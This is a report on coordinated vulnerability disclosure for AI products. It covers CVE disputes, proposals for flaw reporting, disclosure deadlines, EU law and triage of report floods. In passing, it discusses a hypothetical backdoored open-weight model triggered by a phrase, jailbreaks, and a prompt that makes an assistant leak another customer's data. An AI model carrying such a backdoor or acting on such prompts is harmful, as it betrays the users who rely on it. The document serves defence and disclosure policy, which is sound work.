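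Labels on model hubs raise a similar problem. With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded their attack files several weeks after the CVE IDs became public. The site labelled two of the Skops attacks "Safe", although none of its scanners supported the Skops format, and labelled harmless Keras models with Lambda layers "Unsafe". Under the CVE rules, these are probably errors by an imperfect detection tool, but Hugging Face could still fix the false "Safe" labels by marking the files as unchecked. In the survey, 39 of the 53 respondents said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners.

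### The dispute over Ray

Ray's developers promised much less than Keras's did. Companies often use Ray to spread the work of training and running models across many machines. CVE-2023-48022 concerns the interface through which users submit jobs, which had no login, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run code on the machines. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, replied that running users' code was the product's purpose and that it had told people in the documentation to use Ray only inside a strictly controlled network. The CVE record was published with a note that Anyscale disputed it.

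In March 2024 Oligo Security reported that attackers had been breaking into Ray installations on the open internet for at least seven months, stealing passwords and keys and using the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Some security scanners did not report the problem because whether it was a vulnerability was disputed, so companies could be exposed without getting a warning.

Anyscale released a tool that let users check whether their installation was open to the internet. Late in 2025, Ray 2.52 added a built-in login that uses a secret token, but users had to turn it on, so they could continue to leave Ray open. Oligo reported another wave of attacks at about the same time.

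The current CVE rules partly support both sides. CNAs should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it lets an attacker exploit the product directly, but they may make an exception for defaults that are "consistently well-documented and widely-known". A well-documented change that an authorised user makes to the defaults should not normally count as a vulnerability. Anyscale had documented the danger, but given the number of break-ins, many users apparently did not know about it or did not realise that their own installation was exposed.

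Anyscale was right that Ray had never promised to keep out someone already on the network, but the lack of a login was still a weakness that a specific change could reduce, and thousands of people had a reason to know about it. Publishing the record with Anyscale's objection was sensible, but the "disputed" label was mistakenly taken to mean that the weakness was harmless.

A newer CVE policy could lead to a different result in a case like this. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets conditions for large AI companies that want to assign IDs to vulnerabilities their models find in other people's software. Under these conditions, they should not assign an ID if an attack works only on installations that the supplier does not support or that have little relevance to real-world security. This should keep out many of the reports that forum participants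 complained about. But Ray servers on the open internet were unsupported installations, and attackers were using thousands of them. The rule would work better if evidence of real attacks overrode the supplier's statement about what it supports.

Disputes can also be slow. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) describe a case in which a supplier that was also a CNA did not at first accept that a reported issue was a vulnerability. Another CNA challenged this on the researcher's behalf and eventually published the record itself. The Board said the 72-hour limit for assigning an ID was meant to start only once someone had decided that a vulnerability existed, so an argument over that decision can take much longer. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) show that members disagreed about how to handle disputes that are never resolved. Some wanted a group with a range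 of views to make a final decision, while others preferred to publish both sides and let users judge.

### Should a model have its own CVE ID?

Keras and Ray are ordinary software, so people argued only about what their developers had promised. People also disagree about whether a trained model is the kind of product that can have a vulnerability.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model's response to a hostile prompt usually isn't a vulnerability in the model. It compares a model to a database behind a badly written website. If the site passes a visitor's text straight to the database, an attacker can use it to extract private records. The database is working as designed, so the website is what needs fixing. Similarly, a model that answers a hostile prompt is turning an input into an output, as it always does. The application around it should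 control who can send prompts and what happens to the answers.

Nvidia suggests asking whether the model failed at its intended job in a way that broke a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for an ID to help users fix it. It says the answer to both questions is almost always no, because any model can leak training data or give wrong answers to crafted inputs. It makes an exception for a backdoor planted by poisoning the training data. In that case, a particular set of weights contains a particular defect that an ID could track.

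The point about usefulness is strong, because users would learn very little from separate records for thousands of models that can all be manipulated. The claim that the model is working as designed is weaker, because it depends on what the developer promised. If a developer advertises a model as able to ignore instructions hidden in documents, and an attack reliably gets past this protection, the model itself does not work as promised. Nvidia's approach also leaves a lot of work to application developers, who may be unable to see or change the weights. Nvidia publishes both models and the software that runs them, so its proposal would spare it CVE records for most problems with its models but not for those in its software.

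Spring and colleagues considered the opposite approach in a thought experiment at CERT/CC. They asked how each stage of handling a vulnerability, from discovery to response, would change if flaws in machine learning had CVE IDs, whether the flaw was in a training method or a single trained model. Researchers had published a great deal about attacks on machine learning but had no clear way to tell the people who ran the systems. CVE IDs could give the two groups a shared way to refer to a flaw.

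CVE-2004-2761 is a precedent for giving an ID to a method. It covers a weakness in the MD5 checksum algorithm rather than a mistake in one program that uses it. The precedent is imperfect because programmers could replace MD5 with a stronger algorithm, whereas nobody can offer users of neural networks a replacement that crafted inputs don't affect.

Problems with models have occasionally received CVE IDs, but inconsistently. Cattell and colleagues cite CVE-2019-20634, in a Proofpoint email filter that revealed its scores. Those scores could help an attacker build a copy of the model and practise evading it. Researchers also found a way to evade a malware detector from Cylance, but that received a CERT/CC notice and no CVE ID. The remedy for Proofpoint's problem was to reveal less information, which fits Nvidia's argument that the fix belongs in the software around the model.

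The CVE Program has been working on this question since August 2024, when it set up a group on AI. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* reports the group's early conclusion that a prompt that only gets past a model's safeguards should generally not receive a CVE ID, but one that exposes personal data or reveals hidden functions could. The CVE Program (2025) planned to review a first draft of the group's playbook in May 2025. By October, the group had brought a draft to the CVE Board. The draft covered prompt injection and unsafe deserialisation, and described most problems as arising in applications rather than in models. The Board had not decided whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post. The general CVE rules that took effect in August 2026 still contain no separate test for models.

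Existing CVE records fit the draft's emphasis on software. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a team of AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57% concerned AI. Roughly two-thirds of these were traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, and the rest, 0.52% of all records, involved attacks on AI systems' behaviour. Because these categories are so small, a few sorting mistakes per thousand records could change the figures considerably. The study also cannot show that models rarely have serious flaws. If CNAs seldom give IDs to flaws in models, the database will contain few of them, however common they are.

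### A separate process for flaws

Cattell and colleagues proposed keeping the existing definition of a vulnerability and creating a parallel system called coordinated flaw disclosure. They defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. A flaw would not require an attacker, so a hiring model that unfairly rejected older applicants could qualify.

The developer would first publish an extended model card, a document describing what the model is for, what it is not for and its known limits. A finder would compare the model's behaviour with the card and submit a report, and an automated system would help reproduce the behaviour. If the developer and the finder disagreed, an independent panel would decide. Accepted reports could go into a public list like the CVE list.

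A developer could try to avoid criticism by describing the model's purpose very narrowly. The proposal therefore lets the scope grow to include common uses the developer did not plan for. If millions of people ask a general chatbot for medical advice, the developer could not dismiss every dangerous answer by saying the model was never meant for medicine.

The panel would find some reports hard to judge. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that a report of bias may itself rest on a biased sample, and that outsiders may be unable to tell. A developer could reject a valid report by citing statistics that nobody else can check. The developer of a hosted model may also change it before the panel can reproduce the result. The proposal would also need funding for the panel and a reason for developers to accept its decisions.

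There is little evidence yet on how well this would work. *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, a note from AI Village, which runs public AI hacking events, describes the process as untested and says that the group's second Generative Red Team event would try out parts of it.

### A loader, a backdoor and a jailbreak

Three examples make the differences between these approaches easier to see. The first is the Keras loader that ignored safe mode. The second is an official open-weight model that writes insecure code when given a trigger phrase, because someone poisoned its training data. The third is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules, in this case by producing abusive messages.

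| Approach | Unsafe loader | Backdoored official model | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current CVE rules | Vulnerability in Keras | May be a vulnerability | Usually not, if it only gets past an imperfect safeguard |
| Nvidia | Vulnerability in Keras | Possible exception that deserves an ID | Problem for the application to control |
| CVE IDs for models, as Spring and colleagues explored | Vulnerability in Keras; the existing system already works | ID for that model | ID for the model or for the general weakness |
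| Coordinated flaw disclosure | Ordinary vulnerability disclosure | Flaw, because the behaviour is outside the model's purpose | Flaw, if the model card rules out abusive messages |

Under all four approaches, the loader's behavior counts as a vulnerability in Keras rather than in the malicious file. The result would change if the user had turned safe mode off, because the documentation warned about that. A finder can make the case easier to judge by quoting the sentence in the documentation that the product's behavior contradicts.

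The backdoored model is a good candidate for a CVE ID. The developer meant to publish a safe product, many people may be using it, and they need to know which version to replace. The CVE rules say that a product someone has altered to make it malicious may count as a vulnerability, but that general-purpose malicious code must not. If a stranger made a harmful model and uploaded it under a new name, it would look more like malware, which is a matter for the hub rather than the CVE system.

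Fine-tuned copies make the backdoor harder to track. Products with the same vulnerable code share an ID under the CVE rules, but the rules don't specify whether products with the same weights should too. Fine-tuning may also have weakened the backdoor in some copies but not others, so someone would have to test the copies.

The jailbreak fits the CVE system worst. A CVE record should list which versions are affected and which are fixed, but the jailbreak might work 12% of the time on one version of a model and 2% of the time on the next. It may also work on models from several developers. A flaw report could list the success rate for each model, which would be more informative than calling one version vulnerable and the next one fixed.

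If the same kind of prompt instead makes the customer-service assistant reveal another customer's order, the assistant has a vulnerability under any of the four approaches. The company promised its customers privacy, an ordinary customer can carry out the attack, and the company can fix it by letting the assistant read only the current customer's records. The vulnerability may not need a CVE ID, because the company can fix its own service without asking its customers to do anything. The model's developer should still hear about the prompt, since other companies may have given the same model access to private records.

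## Reporting a finding to everyone affected

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI product may have to report it to the product's supplier, the model's developer and other companies that use the same model. A clear report lets each of them check its own product without asking the finder for more information.

### What to put in the report

Suppose a researcher finds that one field in a request lets a customer run commands on the customer-service assistant's inference server. The table shows a report the researcher might send, with invented details. It draws on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software.

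| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | 2.3 to 2.6, all tested; 2.2 is safe; older versions unknown |
| Conditions | Default settings; the attacker needs an ordinary customer account |
| Smallest reproduction | One short request that creates an empty file, with a ready-made test copy of the server |
| Impact | The attacker can read the model and customers' questions; no sign of real attacks so far |
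| Proposed fix | Treat the field as data and never as part of a command; draft patch attached |
| Other products | Two other servers contain the same code; the finder has told both |
| Publication | Reported on 18 January; the finder plans to publish on 4 March, 45 days later |

The reproduction should include only what is needed to trigger the flaw. The maintainers can then see which field causes the problem and send the same request again to test their fix.

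A report about a model's behaviour also needs the settings, the number of trials and the success rate. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers want to know how the finder accessed the model. For example, people can use Claude on Anthropic's website, through Anthropic's API or inside another product such as the code editor Cursor. Most reporting forms have a field for only the model's name or leave the finder to describe the rest.

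CERT/CC accepts reports under a pseudonym. It gives the finder's contact details to suppliers unless the finder objects, so anyone who wants to stay anonymous should say so on the form.

Finders who use AI should confirm the flaw themselves and tell the recipient that AI was involved. OpenAI has a security engineer review each automated finding before sending it. Anthropic promises in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* that a human researcher has generally confirmed each report. However, its public dashboard shows that by 2 November 2026 Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them without a check by one of its outside security firms. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

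### Choosing the recipient

| Finding | First recipient | Who else may need it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability in an open-source library | Its maintainers, through a private GitHub advisory | Projects that copied the code |
| Vulnerability in a commercial product or hosted service | The supplier's security address | Suppliers of the component at fault |
| Malicious model | The hub operator | Other hubs, with the file's checksum |
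| Vulnerability that a bounty covers | The bounty platform, if its terms are acceptable | Maintainers, if the terms allow it |
| Harmful behaviour in a model | The developer's safety team | Developers of other models that behave the same way |
| Vulnerability in many suppliers' products | CERT/CC | Suppliers that CERT/CC identifies |

A private GitHub advisory lets a finder and a project's maintainers discuss a vulnerability out of public view. The maintainers of Directus, an open-source data platform, review each private report by hand. If the problem is real, they release a patch, request a CVE ID and then publish the advisory. An ordinary GitHub issue would make the vulnerability public immediately, so OpenAI avoids reporting through public issue trackers by default.

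Large AI developers often have more than one channel for reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* sends security vulnerabilities to a reporting form and jailbreaks to a separate email address. OpenAI runs separate bounties for safety and security, but its staff may move a report from one to the other, so finders don't have to guess how the company will classify a problem.

Before accepting a bounty, a finder should check whether its terms forbid telling anyone else. In its bounty terms, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability to a third party until the company confirms in writing that they may. The terms allow researchers to report similar vulnerabilities elsewhere. CERT/CC advises finders to consider the legal effects of any non-disclosure agreement before they submit a report.

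The law can also discourage wide reporting. According to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, a French law protects good-faith finders who report only to ANSSI, the national cyber security agency. A finder who relied on that protection would have to depend on the agency to tell everyone else affected.

### When nobody answers

CERT/CC often finds that suppliers are unprepared for reports from outsiders, particularly when the supplier is small or new, as many AI companies are. Even a well-known finder may get no reply. By 2 November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports, leaving 29% without a response, although some of those reports were only days old.

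If a second attempt through another channel also fails, the finder can warn the supplier and then publish, or ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help. *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, published by CERT/CC, says that CERT/CC first checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It may decline a valid report if the severity is low or its staff are too busy. If it accepts, it tries to reach the supplier and plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt, or on another date agreed with the finder.

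Asking CERT/CC for help means more people will know about the vulnerability before it becomes public. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows it to inform anyone it trusts who can help with the solution. They often include suppliers whose products turn out to be safe, and sometimes operators of critical infrastructure.

CERT/CC's form also carried a warning that CISA would accept reports only through its own new system, VINCE-NT, after 17 November 2026. Finders who want the US government to act should use that system, even if they have already contacted CERT/CC.

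There is no standard time to wait before asking a coordinator for help. Anthropic currently aims to contact one after 30 days without a reply and will shorten this to 15 days for reports sent from January 2027. Other finders could reasonably do the same.

### One flaw, several suppliers

The assistant combines a developer's model, a hosting provider's machines and the company's own code. Someone who finds a problem through the chat window may not know which of these caused it, or even whose model the assistant uses. The company is usually the best first contact because it knows its suppliers and can switch off a dangerous feature. The finder should still ask the company to pass the report on, since the developer's other customers could have the same problem.

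The finder's job is harder when a prompt works on models from several developers. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads CERT/CC's work on AI incidents, points out in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that a finder who notices a problem in one model is not checking every other supplier for it. A finder who does check has to report to each developer separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to contact a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

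Developers have little incentive to notify everyone else affected on the finder's behalf. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues' study, presented in 2026, compared 12 prominent systems for reporting AI problems. The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The table gives the main results. An incident is an event that has caused harm or broken a policy, and a hazard is a set of conditions that could lead to an incident.

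| System | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports? | Coordinates with other organisations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
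| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, on attacks against AI | Incidents | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| AVID, a vulnerability database | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 6 | 13–19 | No | No |
| Mozilla's 0DIN bounty | Vulnerabilities, hazards, some incidents | 9 | 10 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | All three | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
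| AIAAIC, an incident repository | All three | 9 | 10 | No | No |
| OECD's incident monitor | All three | 7 | 29 | No | Yes |

Of the 12 systems, only three allow anonymous reports, while eight coordinate with other organisations and nine allow public disclosure. Their forms have 7 to 53 fields. A short form is easier to complete, but the recipient may have to ask for missing details later.

The count of eight probably overstates how much coordination happens, because a policy can allow coordination that rarely takes place. The eight include systems run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the kind of developers that the study found rarely share reports with competitors.

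The forms also leave out information that recipients want. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has already published the problem or is about to, which affects how urgently a supplier must respond. Only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence of a flaw.

The team chose prominent systems, two of them run by OpenAI, and looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026. The results don't describe every AI supplier, and some forms may have changed since.

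### What FLARE-AI does

Longpre and colleagues used these results to build FLARE-AI, an open-source website that turns one report into a standard file for many recipients. The finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the third answer is yes, the site directs the finder to the proper authorities and does not accept the material.

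The first two answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are required, and finders can complete up to about 30. The site then uses the affected models to suggest which developers, coordinators and databases should receive the report. Finders can choose among these recipients, or download the report as a file and send it themselves. FLARE-AI does not store the report by default, to avoid creating a central collection of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal.

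Researchers can report a finding through VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. Staff at CERT/CC and its parent institute's AI incident team review these reports. If a report warrants it, they contact the affected developers, suppliers and integrators, and can assign a CVE ID or publish a notice.

The paper describes a site that automatically delivers reports to the organisations a finder chooses from a list of dozens. When the site launched on 1 July 2026, it was still a demonstration. Finders could create and download reports, but the site delivered them only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Carnegie Mellon University lists VINCE among the working connections, but the project has not announced that full delivery is available. Finders should therefore ask each recipient to confirm that the report has arrived.

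FLARE-AI should save finders time, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. This helped the team correct confusing questions but could not show what suppliers would do with the reports. Longpre and colleagues also leave to future work flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or dependence on another company's model. These are among the hardest cases in the supply chain, because the finder may not know which products to name.

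A private message to the maintainers is still safer for a vulnerability in one library, because fewer people can leak it. FLARE-AI is more useful for a jailbreak that works on many models, since each developer has to respond separately anyway.

### What CERT/CC had learned by 2024

CERT/CC's parent institute at Carnegie Mellon set up an AI Security Incident Response Team in August 2023, mainly to serve defence and national security organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports that, by May 2024, the team's leaders regarded AI vulnerabilities as cyber security vulnerabilities that can occur anywhere in a system, including the software that runs on graphics chips. They therefore wanted to keep and adapt existing procedures. But they found that the complexity of AI systems made problems harder to diagnose,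 and that tools for finding vulnerabilities were not yet good enough.

Finding vulnerabilities in ordinary code has since become much easier. Anthropic's thousands of reports came from AI models searching open-source projects. Tools for finding backdoors in model weights have improved less. FLARE-AI has given people who find flaws in models a clearer route to CERT/CC.

It is still unclear who can fix a flaw. CERT/CC's notice about classifiers trained by gradient descent had no obvious recipient, and a standard form would not have helped find one.

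### How long suppliers get

Finders' deadlines are changing quickly. Until 13 November 2026, Google's Project Zero usually published details 30 days after a fix. It now publishes them 90 days after reporting the vulnerability, whether or not the supplier has released a fix, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* shortens that deadline in two stages. On 16 November, Anthropic also announced shorter deadlines in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

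| Organisation | Current deadline | Planned change | If attackers are already using the vulnerability | Reasons for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | — | Sooner, with no fixed limit | Changes to standards or core parts of operating systems |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 7 days | Risk of very widespread harm; five exceptions in 12 years |
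| Anthropic | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high or critical severity and 45 for the rest | 7 days, with 7 more on request | 14 more days if a fix is close; longer for difficult fixes |
| OpenAI | None | — | May publish without consent | Usually waits for the supplier's consent |

Project Zero's new rule can delay publication or bring it forward. If a supplier fixed a vulnerability on day 47, Project Zero would have published the details on day 77 under the old policy, but now waits until day 90. If the fix came on day 85, the publication date moves from day 115 to day 90. Users then have only five days to install the fix before the details appear, and a company that depends on the product has to fit its own testing and release into the same five days.

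*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) gives two main reasons for Project Zero's change. AI has made it more likely that attackers will find the same vulnerability independently, and it can help them work out an attack from a patch almost immediately. Keeping the details private after a fix therefore protects users less than it used to. Anthropic agrees that independent discovery is now more likely, but it will still usually wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, a delay that can help only against attackers who don't study the patch.

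The two also disagree about severity. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a vulnerability can do but not how likely attackers are to find it, so Project Zero uses one deadline for everything it reports. Anthropic sets longer deadlines for less serious vulnerabilities and usually accepts the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who rates a vulnerability as medium instead of high would gain 15 days. This is a weakness in the policy, but the longer deadlines also let a small project deal with its most dangerous problems first.

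CERT/CC argues against deadlines shorter than 45 days, saying that large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet and that a shorter period would not realistically help. Suppliers raised similar objections with Project Zero, fearing that a sudden change would expose users to unfixed vulnerabilities, push less serious reports ahead of worse ones, or make some suppliers stop trying to meet the deadline. Project Zero responded by phasing in the change over more than a year.

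A recent case supports both sides. The security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical vulnerability in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that Wiz independently found the same vulnerability and a second one that was also part of the response. Attackers could presumably have found them too. But maintainers, OpenAI and companies such as Cloudflare spent about two months preparing the response, twice as long as a 30-day deadline would allow. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI used the experience to draw up a plan in which maintainers decide who learns about a vulnerability first.

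Anthropic says that rediscovery is becoming more common but gives no rate, so it is hard to tell whether 30 days is better than 45. Its own reports suggest that many projects will miss either deadline. Maintainers had patched 629 (12%) of the 5,087 vulnerabilities by 2 November, although many had not yet had 90 days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that some serious reports had already passed the old deadline without publication. Anthropic gave those maintainers another 30 days.

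OpenAI's policy gives maintainers the most flexibility, but neither maintainers nor users can predict when a vulnerability will become public. An independent finder has less influence than OpenAI, so they should usually name a disclosure date in the first report. For a small machine learning library, 45 days is reasonable, with an offer of more time if the maintainers are making progress.

### Reporting duties under EU law

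The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets legally binding deadlines, unlike the ones finders give suppliers. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting, as well as severe security incidents.

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer learns of the exploitation or incident |
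| Fuller notification | 72 hours after it learns of it |
| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other protection is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the fuller notification |

Manufacturers submit these through what *Policy Pulse* calls the CRA Single Reporting Platform, which passes them to a national response team and the EU's cyber security agency. A finder's report starts the 24-hour period only if it gives the manufacturer reliable evidence of real attacks. Finders who have such evidence should put it at the top of the report.

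Manufacturers' duties will widen on 11 December 2027, when they will have to have and enforce a coordinated disclosure policy. If they find a vulnerability in a component, including an open-source one, they will also have to tell whoever maintains the component and share any code they write to fix it. For example, a manufacturer whose red team found a flaw in an open-source inference server would have to tell the server's maintainers, even if it had already protected its own product.

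The Act largely exempts people who develop open-source software without making a business of it, so volunteers who maintain a small machine learning library have no duty to report. A company that sells a product containing the library is responsible for that product. Foundations and similar organisations that support open-source software intended for commercial use have lighter duties. They need a security policy and must report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent they are involved in development, but they cannot be fined under the Act.

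In November 2025 the European Commission proposed using the Act's platform as the basis for a single entry point for incident reports under several other EU laws. Companies would have fewer places to report to, but the change would not help a finder identify the suppliers of an AI product.

The Act clearly covers a commercial inference server. It may not cover the company with the assistant if the company only offers the assistant on its website, because the Act covers online processing mainly when a product depends on it. It is less clear whether the Act covers a file that contains only weights, since it defines software as computer code.

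## Sorting large numbers of reports and choosing what to fix first

A finder's deadline applies whether the supplier receives one report that month or hundreds. Before anyone writes a fix, someone has to work out which reports describe real vulnerabilities and which of those are urgent. AI has made reports much easier to produce, but people still have to spend time checking them.

### More reports of every kind

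Stenberg (2025), a maintainer of the data-transfer tool curl, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that the project was getting three or four security reports a week. It had seven experienced maintainers to assess them, and one report could occupy several of them for hours or days. By late October 2026 about ten reports were arriving each day, roughly 20 times as many, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

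Some of the reports are good, so the maintainers can't ignore them all. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*, announced a release that fixed 24 vulnerabilities, one of which could let an attacker run code in unlikely circumstances.

More than 700 people registered for the CVE Program's online forum on the subject in July 2026. Speakers described many duplicate and made-up reports among the real ones. Ken Williams of Broadcom said that organisations sometimes find a vulnerability themselves and then receive the same finding from outsiders months later. Erick Galinkin of Nvidia described reports with fabricated evidence, and Jessy Ayala, who co-wrote the study of Huntr's bounties, described reports that cite files and functions that don't exist in the project.

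A confirmed report creates more work for companies that use the affected software. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat, which sells products built from open-source software, said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to tell which products contain a vulnerable component. Matching components to products incorrectly leads to false alarms, which staff check by hand.

Some participants said the number of reports had grown at least tenfold. Open-source maintainers tended to say that automation had done little to reduce their manual work, while researchers were more positive. The organisers treated the poll as a trial, and people who were struggling may have been more likely to attend, so the poll doesn't show how common these problems are.

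Several speakers rejected claims of a catastrophe. In his talk "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that CVE IDs are names, so a longer list doesn't necessarily mean more danger. Part of the growth comes from more organisations recording vulnerabilities. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence added that the number of published vulnerabilities is growing much faster than the number attackers use.

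They are probably right that the danger to users has grown more slowly than the list. But this doesn't help maintainers much, because they have to check a report before they know whether it matters. The list has also grown faster than Gamblin expected. In April he forecast 70,135 new CVEs for 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 93,450 by early November.

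### What triage costs

Suppose the maintainers of an inference server receive 400 reports a month. They could deal with each one as follows:

1. Look for evidence of real attacks, and move any report that has it to the front of the queue.
2. Check that the version, files and functions in the report exist.
3. Search earlier reports for the same faulty code. Titles are a poor guide, because two AI-written reports can describe one mistake very differently.
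4. Run the reproduction on an isolated machine.
5. Decide whether the result counts as a vulnerability in the product.
6. Set a severity, choose someone to fix the problem, and tell the finder the decision and the reasons.

If this takes an average of 45 minutes, 400 reports take 300 hours, which is nearly two people's full-time work. If 10% of the reports are valid, the team finds 40 vulnerabilities and spends 7.5 hours on triage for each. More generally:

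hours per valid report = hours per report ÷ share of reports that are valid

The number of reports determines the total workload, but the time spent per valid report depends on what share of them are valid. It would be 37.5 hours if 2% were valid and 1.5 hours if half were.

Maintainers can spend less time reviewing reports by requiring a working reproduction. Suppose checking the reproduction takes five minutes per report and 240 of the 400 reports fail. The maintainers then spend 45 minutes on each of the other 160. The table is also based on the assumptions that all 40 valid reports pass the check, that writing a fix takes six hours, and that checking and correcting a finder's patch takes three.

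| Requirement | Triage | Fixing | Total for each vulnerability fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 hours | 240 hours | 13.5 hours |
| Working reproduction | 153 hours | 240 hours | 9.8 hours |
| Working reproduction and proposed patch | 153 hours | 120 hours | 6.8 hours |

The saving would be smaller if AI tools produced convincing reproductions of harmless bugs. A strict rule could also turn away someone who has noticed a real break-in but can't reproduce it, so reports with evidence of attacks should be exempt.

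Proposed patches need careful review. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two AI models write patches for six serious and complex vulnerabilities. Few patches fully fixed the problem without wrongly changing how the program behaved, and some passed the tests without correcting the underlying mistake. However, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said at the CVE Program's forum that about 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no human changes. The six vulnerabilities were probably harder to fix than a bank's everyday ones, and a reviewer may also accept an incomplete patch.

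Shorter reports would help too. Stig Palmquist of CPAN, an archive of Perl software, told the forum that long AI-generated text makes real findings harder to assess. The curl project asks finders to explain the problem briefly in their own words. Ayala's team is developing MINT, a tool that checks whether the files mentioned in a report exist, rates the report's severity by the project's own rules and writes a summary for the maintainer, who makes the decision.

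Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked finders to report low- or medium-severity vulnerabilities as public GitHub issues. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explained that the main maintainers were overloaded and that the team could quickly rate over 90% of submissions from recent years as below high severity. Anyone can now help assess these reports, and finders can see what others have already submitted.

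Attackers can also read the reports before a fix exists. That risk is reasonable for a project whose maintainers can judge severity reliably, but it would be greater for an inference server like Nvidia's Triton, where a minor leak became serious when combined with two other weaknesses.

### The pilot for AI companies

Some of these reports come from the companies that develop the AI models. The CVE Program's pilot for CNAs at large AI companies would make them do more of the checking. A person must validate each finding, and the company must provide evidence that others can reproduce. The company must also check for duplicates and, where feasible, propose a fix or another remedy unless the supplier doesn't want one.

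The company also has to check whether another CNA should assign the ID. If the supplier is a CNA, the company must let the supplier assign the ID. If the product's security policy names another CNA, the company must work with that CNA unless its terms are too restrictive. If the supplier isn't a CNA, the company must tell the supplier that it can choose any CNA. The company can assign the ID and publish the record itself after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

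The ordinary 72-hour rule for CNAs covers vulnerabilities that are already public, whereas this rule could apply to one that is still secret. Three days is very little time for a volunteer project. Daniel Larson of CISA told the forum that overloaded suppliers may already struggle to confirm findings within the usual deadlines.

The pilot also requires AI companies to notify suppliers before publishing and, where they can, to avoid exposing users to unfixed vulnerabilities. The sensible reading is that a company can reserve an ID after 72 hours but should keep the record private until the agreed publication date, though writing this into the rule would be safer. The pilot is due to run for six months, after which the CVE Program will decide whether to continue, change or end it.

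### Fewer details in the national database

The National Vulnerability Database has a similar backlog. NIST added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," said Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

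When NIST limited this work to priority records in April 2026, it also moved its backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some serious vulnerabilities and lets users request details by email.

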